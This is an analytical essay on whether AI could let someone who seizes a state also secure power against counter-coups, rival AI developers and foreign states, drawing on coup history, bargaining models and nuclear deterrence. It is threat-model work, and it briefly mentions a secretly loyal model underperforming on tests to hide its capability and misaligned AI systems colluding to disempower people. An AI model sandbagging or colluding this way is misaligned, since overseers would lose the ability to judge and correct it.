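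AI could help a ruler resist a counter-coup in two ways. If it gives him control of television, telephones and messaging, a challenger will find it hard to persuade anyone that the army has changed sides. And robots that obey him will act without waiting to see who is winning. Say the capital has 100 units and the challenger needs 51 to prevail. If 30 of the units are loyal robots, every human commander knows that the challenger has to win over 73 percent of the human units instead of 51 percent.

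A ruler who controls communications may be better able to stop opponents from coordinating than to win support. Officers who know that the ruler's AI can imitate any voice will stop believing what they hear over the radio, including true statements from the ruler that a revolt has failed. They may rely instead on what they can see from their barracks.

A coup using AI may also deter challengers less than an ordinary one. In Sudduth's account, coup leaders are safe at first because their victory has shown how much armed support they have. If someone takes the capital by hacking its robots, officers learn that he had access to the robots that night, but not whether anyone supports him or whether he will still have access next week. They would have much more reason to hold back if his machines had defeated an army brigade in open battle.

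### Partners, excluded officers, loyalists and crowds

If Sudduth and Bell are right about insiders, the ruler's partners in the coup are the most dangerous people early on. Goldring and Matthews, in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, find that dictators gain from purging the people who helped them seize power, since they have proved willing to overthrow a ruler. But dictators who purge those who command troops lose help they need against outsiders.

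Loyal automated forces would lower that cost. Surveillance would also help because there are few partners to watch, though they may use the same system and know its weaknesses. Cutting off communications does little against partners who meet in person every morning. A partner who can command or alter the AI systems remains a threat even if he loses his soldiers, as in the juntas described in the previous section.

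Officers whom the coup has excluded or frightened, like Nigeria's northerners, are more numerous and further away. AI that reads their messages and tracks their movements could catch a plot that takes months to organise. Governments already catch many plots without AI. Conspiracies make up about a quarter of the events on the Cline Center list, though governments sometimes invent conspiracies to justify arrests. But a mutiny among men who share a grievance may need hardly any planning, so there may be little to detect before it starts.

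Robots could guard the armouries and block the roads into the capital. The ruler could also cut off a rebellious garrison's communications, but he might then be unable to command its loyal soldiers. The officers would still have weapons, local knowledge and men who trust them. Units at the front are particularly hard to disarm while they are fighting an enemy, and in Burkina Faso they were the ones that rebelled.

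The deposed president and his loyal ministers, guards and generals matter most in the first days, when officers may still expect them to return. In Benin they were back in power within a day. Surveillance could help the new ruler find them quickly, automated forces could hold the palace against them, and control of the broadcasters could keep the president off the air. But the president would still have a legal claim to office, and soldiers, AI companies and AI systems trained to follow the law may obey him because of it.

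Crowds seldom bring down a ruler by themselves. Protests removed 31 of the 773 leaders in Sudduth and Bell. More often, crowds affect what soldiers do, by showing which side is popular and forcing soldiers to decide whether to shoot. AI surveillance can identify the organisers, and a ruler who controls the phone network can make it harder for people to gather. If he had automated police that would use force, he would not have to rely on human soldiers to shoot. But as long as he also has a human army, its officers can still see a huge crowd in the street and change their minds about who will win.

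### A year of risk in numbers

AI would reduce these dangers only from the day the ruler could use it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new ruler has a 3 percent chance of falling to a counter-coup each month. His risk over a year is then 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31 percent. If AI control cuts the monthly risk by three quarters from the first day, to 0.75 percent, his risk over the year is 1 − 0.9925^12, or about 9 percent.

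If the same control starts only after six months, the ruler faces the full risk for the first half of the year. His risk of being overthrown within the year is then 1 − 0.97^6 × 0.9925^6, or about 20 percent, so he loses about half of the protection he would have had with control from the start.

The cost of delay also depends on when the danger is greatest. The table compares three patterns with nearly the same total risk.

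| Monthly risk without AI | Yearly risk without AI control | With AI control from the first day | With AI control after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent throughout | 31 percent | 9 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 percent for six months, then 1 percent | 31 percent | 9 percent | 28 percent |
| 1 percent for six months, then 5 percent | 31 percent | 9 percent | 13 percent |

If the ruler's partners are the main threat, the danger probably comes early, and machines that give him control only in the second half of the year would hardly help him. If the coup has temporarily intimidated everyone, as Sudduth's theory suggests, he may be able to wait for the machines. In Sudduth's theory this period of safety lasts about three years, which would be long enough to complete many building programmes.

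A risk of 3 percent a month is high by historical standards. Coups of both kinds removed 149 of the 773 leaders in Sudduth and Bell, or 19 percent, over their whole time in office. Sudduth estimates that a typical dictator faces a risk of no more than about 2.5 percent a year. At that level, removing three quarters of the risk would lower it by less than two percentage points, and the ruler might have more to fear from a foreign army. The 3 percent figure better suits someone in Ironsi's position, surrounded by a hostile army.

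The assumption that AI removes three quarters of the risk is also a guess, and the true share probably differs between challengers. Suppose the ruler's partners account for half of the 3 percent monthly risk and everyone else for the other half. If AI removes 90 percent of the danger from everyone else but only half of the danger from partners, 0.9 percent a month remains, or about 10 percent over a year. Five sixths of that comes from the partners, so better street cameras would reduce his remaining risk very little.

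### The last chance to resist

The calculation so far assumes the officers don't know that robots will replace them. If they do know, they may prefer to rebel before it happens, like the garrison commander in an earlier example. AI could then make the first months more dangerous than they would be without it.

Rulers have provoked coups by trying to weaken or remove their army commanders. Sudduth cites President Milton Obote of Uganda, who tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and lost power to him in 1971. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Within 17 hours the army had occupied the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

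But neither Obote nor Sharif had recently come to power in a coup, and new coup leaders have been able to do more without permanently losing power. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, led a coup against him in July 1971 and held Khartoum for about three days. Other officers refused to join al-Atta, and Nimeiry returned to power and had him executed.

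Sudduth's formal model explains the difference. Suppose the officers have a 10 percent chance of removing the ruler just after his coup, but this will recover to 40 percent in a few years if he leaves them alone. He can weaken them until their later chance is also 10 percent without giving them a reason to rebel now. If he weakens them any further, they do better to rebel at once. Replacing them with machines would reduce their later chance to almost nothing, so in this model they would have a strong reason to rebel before he could do it.

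But in the model, failed plotters lose only their share of the spoils. Real officers who expect to be executed if they fail, and to receive a pension if they do nothing, may prefer the pension to a 10 percent chance of victory. The ruler can also weaken them in steps. If surveillance cuts the officers' chance of winning now from 10 to 5 percent, he can safely cut their chance of winning later to 5 percent too, and then repeat the process.

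The fear of a last chance could make the first year more dangerous for the ruler whose AI control starts after six months. If the fear doubles the monthly risk to 6 percent until then, his risk over the year is 1 − 0.94^6 × 0.9925^6, or about 34 percent, compared with 31 percent if he had never planned to use AI. The two first-year risks would be equal if the monthly risk before AI control were about 5.2 percent. He might still think the plan worthwhile, because the second year would be much safer. Over two years his risk would be about 40 percent with AI and 52 percent without it.

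An announced date makes matters worse for the ruler. If everyone knows that the robots will take over in June, every officer knows that the others also have to act before then, so they can more easily expect one another to move. A secret delivery schedule would give them no such date. How the ruler treats the people he removes may matter too. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* points out that executions can make a dictator look strong but can also alarm surviving elites, who fear they will be next, while demotions may seem less threatening. Demotions may also make him look weak.

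If the AI systems are already in place and obey the coup leader on the first day, officers have no later deadline to push them into a counter-coup. Their last chance to stop him was before the coup, when they may not have known that anyone was planning one.

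## Whether rival holders of frontier AI can check the new rulers

Replacing soldiers with machines doesn't remove rival companies that have advanced AI of their own. Forethought reasons that if everyone had access to AI capable of helping someone seize power, different actors could keep one another in check. This suggests a reply to the single-step claim. If a usurper controls one developer's AI, and two other developers in the same country have systems that are almost as good, he still has to deal with them after he takes the capital, so consolidation remains a separate phase.

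Foreign states can also hold rival AI, but the next section covers them because a usurper can't send police to arrest a foreign government.

### Adding a rival to the strength model

In the model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, a ruler with a strength of 10 could expel partners with strengths of 3 and 4 and rule alone. If there is also an AI developer with a strength of 8, the four parties have a total strength of 25. Expelling anyone who resists then takes a strength of more than 12.5, so the ruler can no longer do it alone.

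The parties with strengths of 3 and 4 could join the developer against the ruler, but they won't, because the developer is stronger than the two of them combined and could expel them next. The ruler, the developer and the party with 3 can safely rule together, since none of them is stronger than the other two combined. The party with 4 would also be a safe third partner, but it would want a larger share, so the others expel it. The ruler has to bargain again, and the remaining three parties divide the spoils 48, 38 and 14 percent.

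The same rules give a less obvious result for weaker rivals.

| Rival's strength | Who ends up ruling | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | The ruler alone | He is stronger than everyone else combined |
| Between 3 and 7 | The rival and the parties with 3 and 4 | Together they can expel the ruler, and none of them could then expel the other two |
| Between 7 and 10 | The ruler, the rival and the party with 3 | The smaller parties can't trust a rival that could expel them both afterwards |

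(Exact ties, such as a rival with a strength of exactly 4, can change the outcome.)

A rival with a strength of 5 is therefore more dangerous to the ruler than one with 8, because the smaller parties can trust it. The three allies are less certain to win than they are in the model. By Myerson's formula, with s = 1.5, their combined strength of 12 would beat the ruler's 10 only about 57 percent of the time. Even so, a ruler who checks only that he is stronger than each rival could badly misjudge his position.

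### What a rival needs before it counts

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and ran Yukos, one of the country's largest oil companies. Armed agents arrested him on his plane that October. By the end of 2004 the state had auctioned off Yukos's main production unit, which ended up with the state oil company Rosneft. Yukos's money, engineers and oil did not protect it from a government that controlled the police and the courts.

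An AI developer could be just as exposed, because a state can occupy its data centres, cut off their electricity and arrest its executives. To count as a rival after a seizure of power, the developer needs AI comparable to the ruler's, computers it still controls, a way to affect events outside those computers, and a reason to resist him instead of joining him. A copy of the model hidden on a disk is no use until somebody finds enough computers to run it.

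The developer may matter most as a supplier to people who have force. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, for example to detect fraud or find software flaws before attackers do. A garrison resisting a usurper might need good AI to keep him out of its radios and drones. Suppose the garrison has a strength of 4 alone and 8 with the developer's help. If the developer helps, the ruler with 10 has to share power with the garrison and the party with 3, even if the developer has no strength of its own.

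Rival AI companies are a better check on the head of an AI company who tries to seize power than on a head of state who does. The government still has an army to use against a company head, and it can ask other developers to help defend it. But a head of state may command the only people who could protect those developers from arrest.

Having several rival developers helps less than it might seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has an 80 percent chance of being capable enough, a 40 percent chance of keeping its computers, a 50 percent chance of finding a way to affect events and a 50 percent chance of choosing to resist. Multiplying these gives an 8 percent chance that it can act against the new rulers. With three such developers, the chance that at least one can act is 1 − 0.92^3, or about 22 percent, if their outcomes are independent. But if the police can raid one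 data centre on the first night, they can probably raid all three, which brings the chance back towards 8 percent.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute in the United States gives some evidence of how hard a government can press a developer under ordinary law. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department had accepted those limits, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

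On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that the government threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

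*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that how much the law allows depends on what the government demands. The government can clearly require a company to put its orders first for a product the company already sells. It is less clear whether the government can demand Claude without the contractual limits, because Anthropic could argue that it sells no such product. An order to retrain the model would be even harder to defend. A usurper whose AI refused his orders would need that kind of retraining, so this legal obstacle matters as long as courts can enforce it.

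But Rozenshtein also points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. President Trump and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the record the government submitted to justify them "slim". In August the court ruled for Anthropic, finding that one of the two designations was invalid under the statute and an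 unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

The other designation rested on a different procurement law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to the wording of the two laws. The first concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority thought that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

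The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that the full court would probably rehear the case.

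Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet it raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Nine months after the ultimatum, the company still had its models, its customers and access to the courts.

Anthropic's contract dispute was with an elected government, and nobody was attempting a coup. A developer should expect at least as much pressure from a determined usurper. Anthropic survived partly because judges could overrule ministers, but a ruler who has just seized the state may ignore or replace judges.

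The dispute also shows how a developer can lose its place in the armed forces by refusing to cooperate. If a government excludes companies that insist on limits and keeps those that don't, the developer most likely to resist a later coup will have the least AI in the army when it happens. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, however, that the government kept using Anthropic's ClaudeGov after the designation, although the appeals court described this work as limited.

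### How close the rivals are

Planned Obsolescence says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years on the capability trends that matter, and it calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. Forethought found that by April 2025 only these three companies had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

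The number of frontier AI developers could shrink. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and it expects data centres to cost far more. A leading company could use its profits to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them. A government could also merge the country's AI development into one project for security reasons, which might give that project a lead of many years. A president who did this before seizing power would have no domestic rivals in frontier AI, and the merger could happen without anyone suspecting a coup.

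Released products are a poor guide to the real gap between AI developers, because developers use models internally for months before selling them. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model two months ago and the other six months ago. If both have kept working at the same pace, the second company's unreleased work is four months ahead.

Some models never reach the public. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI announced its decision to shelve the model. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could do badly on tests to hide how capable it was, so rivals might not know they had fallen behind.

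Access to the AI models best at hacking is narrower still. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release. It first let a small set of customers use the model, then gave access for defensive work to partners including Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Google, a competing AI developer, so that they could fix their software before others had similar tools. Such sharing can reduce the leader's advantage in hacking, but it protects only the organisations the leader selects.

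Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, pose a different problem for a usurper because arresting the developer doesn't remove the copies. But anyone with a copy still needs computers to run it, and the best open model may trail the best private one by much more than the leading companies trail each other.

### What a few months' lead is worth

If capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and about 400 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks (about 8.7 doublings).

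| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | about 400 |
| 8 months | 4 | 16 | about 160,000 |

Faster AI progress could let a ruler govern alone even if a rival developer makes no mistakes and stays the same number of months behind. Assume, very crudely, that a developer's strength is proportional to its AI capability. The ruler has a strength of 10, two smaller parties have 3 and 4, and the rival is four months behind the ruler. If capability doubles every four months, the rival has 5, and the three together have 12, enough to remove the ruler. If it doubles every two months, the rival has 2.5, and the three together have only 9.5, so the ruler can govern alone.

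A factor of 400 also needs a unit. One measure of AI progress is effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in how well developers use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the physical computing power in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, that better algorithms multiply this by 3, and that improvements after the main training multiply it by roughly 3 again. Effective compute therefore grows more than thirtyfold a year, doubling about every two and a half months, and a four-month lead amounts to a factor of about 3.

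The same paper puts the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI models released about four years apart, at close to ten million times. Measured in doublings, a factor of 400 is a little over a third of that growth, or about a year and a half of progress at that pace. A factor of 2 is about 4 percent. A rival that is effectively 18 months behind would be at a serious disadvantage in a contest between hackers, but it would hardly be 400 times weaker in every respect. It might still be able to secure a garrison's communications or warn people about what was happening.

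### Whether AI research is speeding up itself

A doubling time of two weeks would almost certainly require AI to do most of the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the main argument that this could happen. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort should grow at a rate closer to AI's, and technology should advance faster.

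Planned Obsolescence argues that if a company has a lead of a few months around the time when AI matches human AI researchers, there is a good chance it would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than all its competitors'. There might then be no other AI good enough to defend against that company. The post adds that the details depend heavily on how fast AI takes off.

The growth figures are evidence of rapid progress, but they don't establish this feedback, because they describe years in which people did most of the research. They are also rough. The paper's source gives a range of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for the growth of training compute between 2022 and 2024, and the figure for improvements after training is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

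The Hugging Face investigation is a small example of how AI can speed up research about AI. AI agents did the reading quickly, but people still had to spend time catching their mistakes.

Bottlenecks like this one limit the total gain. Cutting the doubling time from four months to two weeks would require research to go about 8.7 times as fast. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, that would be possible only if everything else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took no more than about 12 percent of the original time. If it took a quarter, research could go at most four times as fast, and the doubling time would be at least a month. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress will be less explosive in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, though it expects computer science to be among the faster fields.

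Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 4 months, and every doubling makes AI researchers twice as productive. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, so the next two take 6 and 9 months. If each requires only 1.5 times as much research, it takes three quarters as long, so the next two take 3 and 2.25 months. In this second case, the first eight doublings take a little over 14 months in total, and the ninth takes less than two weeks.

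Even in that fast case, a four-month lead would at that point put the leader ahead by a factor of only about 20, because the follower would have completed about 3.7 doublings while the leader had completed eight. The leader would be ahead by a factor of 400 only if it doubled its capability every two weeks for the whole four months.

If the holder of the most advanced AI stops improving it, perhaps because it has run out of chips, a rival four months behind can reach the same level four months later. A usurper in the lead would have until then to take over the rival's computers or make a deal with the rival. That may be enough time for a ruler who already commands the police.

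Large gaps between developers could also arise without a dramatic feedback loop. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says she expects significant differences between them in any case, along with delays in deployment. She argues that a company can add AI workers by paying for more computing power, but acknowledges that a shortage of it could slow this. The evidence so far is compatible with a moderate speed-up and doesn't rule out a fast one. Anyone who proposes a scenario in which rivals become irrelevant within weeks therefore has to explain what removed the bottlenecks.

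### Rivals that join the ruler

A developer strong enough to resist may prefer a share of power. In the strength model, a rival developer with strength 8 takes 38 percent and helps expel the party with strength 4 instead of restoring the constitution. The ruler has to bargain, so the single-step claim fails, but people outside the deal may be no better off.

A usurper could offer a developer public contracts, electricity for its data centres or protection from competitors. Hadshar describes leading organisations making deals that give others what they want in return for not obstructing the leaders' plans. The developers who accepted the Pentagon's terms showed that competitors won't necessarily unite behind the one that refuses. Accepting those terms was legal and far more ordinary than supporting a coup, so it isn't evidence that they would support one.

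AI progress makes such a bargain hard to trust. In the crude version of the model, a developer with 8 against the ruler's 10 is a little over five weeks behind when capability doubles every four months. If the doubling time falls to two weeks and the lag stays the same, the developer has about 1.4 against the ruler's 10, and he can expel it. A developer that foresees this has good reason to resist while it still can, like the officers who know that robots will replace them. It could ask for guarantees, such as equal access to new models, but these work only if the ruler keeps honouring them once he is strong enough to break them.

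The AI systems might also collude without their owners' involvement. Planned Obsolescence notes that developers will probably train their systems in broadly similar ways, and that badly misaligned systems on opposing sides might cooperate to disempower the people on both. If so, another company's AI would be a weaker check than its separate ownership suggests. The Hugging Face agents are only limited evidence of this risk, because nearly all of them ran the same model and all came from one company.

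### Whether to keep several developers level

Forethought recommends that governments use several suppliers for military AI and avoid a single national AI project unless they need such a project to reduce other risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to frontier AI. If no developer is far ahead, a government threatened by one developer can turn to another, and independent companies can check each other's systems for hidden loyalties.

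The main drawback of keeping rival companies level is the risk to safety. Planned Obsolescence warns that a tighter race leaves developers less time to make their AI obey people reliably, and that keeping companies precisely level would be difficult anyway. With a doubling time of four months, two companies stay within a factor of 2 of each other as long as neither falls more than four months behind. If the doubling time is two weeks, the limit shrinks to two weeks, which is less time than a company might spend testing a model before using it.

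More developers also means more people who might try to seize power. Extra developers therefore reduce the total risk only if they lower each attempt's chance of success by a larger factor than they raise the expected number of attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single developer's leaders have a 2 percent chance of attempting it and would succeed half the time, so the total risk is 1 percent. With five developers, each with the same 2 percent chance of trying, the total risk is lower only if each attempt has less than about a 10 percent chance of success.

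Sharing access to the leading company's AI is an alternative to keeping rival companies equally capable. Where public release would be too dangerous, Forethought suggests giving the strongest general capabilities to many people inside a project, to its auditors, and to both the executive and the legislature. The legislature could then use the best available AI to examine the executive's plans, even if no second company matched the leading one. But if the AI runs only on the leading company's computers, whoever captures that company can switch off everyone else's access on the day they seize power. Copies on separate computers would keep working, but each would be another copy that could be stolen.

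## Whether foreign states can intervene in time

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and no foreign government has a realistic way to remove it. Yet the family can't tell South Korea or Japan what to do. A usurper who captured the leading country in AI might similarly be safe at home without ruling anyone else. Foreign states might therefore be able to stop him from dominating them even if they couldn't reverse his coup.

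Foreign states that want to reverse the coup have to act while somebody inside the country can still take over from its leader. Those that only want to stay independent have until his advantage over them becomes overwhelming, which may be much later.

### When outsiders have reversed a coup

Foreign force has occasionally undone a coup, after delays that ranged from hours to years.

| Coup | What outsiders did | Delay | Result |
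|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 30 September 1991 | Embargoes, then an American force of about 20,000 | Almost three years | President Jean-Bertrand Aristide returned in October 1994 |
| Sierra Leone, 25 May 1997 | Nigerian-led troops took the capital | Almost nine months | President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah returned in March 1998 |
| Niger, 26 July 2023 | Sanctions and a threat of force from ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc | No force used | The junta stayed |
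| Benin, 7 December 2025 | Nigerian air strikes, then West African troops | Hours | The coup failed |

Haiti's junta gave in only when American paratroopers were already in the air. Nigeria had soldiers in Sierra Leone on the day of the coup there, but their first attack on the junta failed, and they did not take Freetown until the following February. In Benin most of the army stayed loyal and President Patrice Talon was free to ask for help, so Nigerian jets could strike the mutineers the same day.

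In all three countries the plotters had a small or divided army, a much stronger state was close by, and foreign governments still recognised a president they could restore or keep in office. Conditions in Niger were much the same, but ECOWAS did not intervene when the junta ignored its one-week deadline to reinstate President Mohamed Bazoum. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, had said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves, and Nigeria's Senate did not want to fight. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions seven months after the coup.

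These well-known cases are not a representative sample, and most coups since 1950 have met no foreign force. But a junta like Haiti's can be safe from domestic opponents for three years and still fall, so a ruler who has dealt with opponents at home hasn't necessarily finished consolidating power. AI could make a small country harder to invade by giving the junta machines that fight when its soldiers would not. If those machines run on foreign data centres, though, the supplier can switch them off without an invasion.

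### When the seized country has nuclear weapons

Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons 17 months before Musharraf's coup in October 1999. The Commonwealth suspended the country from its councils and the United States imposed sanctions, but nobody invaded. Two years later the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and lifted most of the sanctions.

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home, cut his telephone lines and took the briefcase he needed to authorise a nuclear launch. Western governments condemned the coup, but no foreign army intervened. It collapsed after three days because Soviet soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin had rallied the opposition.

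In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, explains why nuclear weapons protect even a much weaker state. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war over matters it cares about enough, such as the survival of its regime. A usurper in Washington or Beijing would inherit this protection as soon as the officers who control the weapons obeyed him. Foreign leaders could not safely find out whether the officers did, so the arsenal would probably deter an invasion even if his control of it were in doubt.

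Foreign states could still help the new ruler's opponents inside the country with money, intelligence, a refuge for the deposed government or access to their own frontier AI. This help would achieve little if machines had already replaced everyone who could use it. The possibility of foreign military intervention is a weak reason to doubt that AI would merge taking power, consolidating it and making it permanent if the seized state is the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons, but a much stronger reason if the state has none.

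### Whether nuclear weapons would also restrain him

A usurper's nuclear-armed rivals have the same protection against him if enough of their weapons would survive his attack to retaliate. Specialists call this ability a secure second strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, names three ways to defeat it: destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles.

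Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, and Winter-Levy says a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads.

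Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of locating each. If the searches are independent, the attacker has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of locating all ten. They may not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine will probably find others like it. In that case, the chance of locating all ten could be closer to 95 percent. Even so, the attacker can't rehearse the whole attack to see whether the method works.

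If one submarine escaped and fired 200 warheads, missile defences that stopped 95 percent of them would let about ten through. For an 80 percent chance of stopping all 200, the defences would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the country.

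Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could overcome these obstacles by the mid-2030s. In his view, they have protected nuclear states because overcoming them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it.

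His main argument is that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, missile defences aren't worth building. They become worthwhile if AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to 100,000 dollars while a rival without such AI still pays 1 million for each missile.

The interceptor in this illustration becomes a hundred times cheaper, whereas Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and even that may be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration 21 to 22 percent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor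 of two to three. Production would also have to become three to five times cheaper for total costs to fall tenfold.

Pimpale replies that components are expensive for the same reason as rockets. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over 100,000 dollars but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Decoys would still favour the side with the missiles. If each missile released one warhead and nine decoys that the defences couldn't tell from the warhead, stopping it would take ten interceptors. Even at 100,000 dollars each, the ten interceptors together would cost as much as the missile.

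Rivals may also be too slow to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. But some of the countermeasures Lalwani describes are quick and cheap, such as hiding mobile launchers under netting or building dummy ones, neither of which requires advanced AI.

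Opinions differ on how long such measures would work. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only buy time for states without comparable AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's views are closer to Fearon's, though Lalwani says a very fast takeoff could change that assessment.

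*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how the prize needed to justify a disarming strike depends on the strike's reliability. If the strike costs I to mount, succeeds with probability π, and brings retaliation that does damage D when it fails, a state gains from attacking only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 when π is 50 percent, about 122 at 90 percent, and about 20 at 99 percent, so a leader who is almost sure of success may attack for a small prize.

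The same paper claims that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual work as well as people, has no equivalent of a second strike. In its model, the winner dominates the loser in every field. That assumption fails if the loser can still launch nuclear missiles from submarines, so it holds only if AI has already defeated the nuclear deterrent.

A rival that expects its deterrent to stop working by 2035 has a reason to act before then, as does the garrison commander who knows that robots are coming. Rendall and his co-authors warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. A usurper might therefore face his most dangerous rivals while he is still building his satellites and interceptors.

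Nuclear deterrence also leaves much of the world unprotected. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and they are more likely to risk a nuclear war for their own survival than for someone else's. A usurper in Washington might be able to dominate Canada even if he could not dominate China. He would also control the nuclear weapons that many American allies rely on for protection.

### Sabotaging the leader's AI

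Rivals could also act before the leader's AI was good enough to threaten their deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The paper argues that every state would expect this, so none would try. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

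*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents for intervention: Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, and more recent cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. North Korea still built a bomb and Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges, so sabotage seems better at delaying a programme than at ending it. A delay may be enough, because setting back the leading AI project by four months would let rivals who are four months behind catch up.

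Rivals first have to know when to strike, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they probably won't. They can count chips and data centres, but this can miss progress from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to such progress. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because it comes too quickly or happens in one of many laboratories they aren't watching. And spying on a rival's AI looks much like trying to steal it, which could provoke a conflict.

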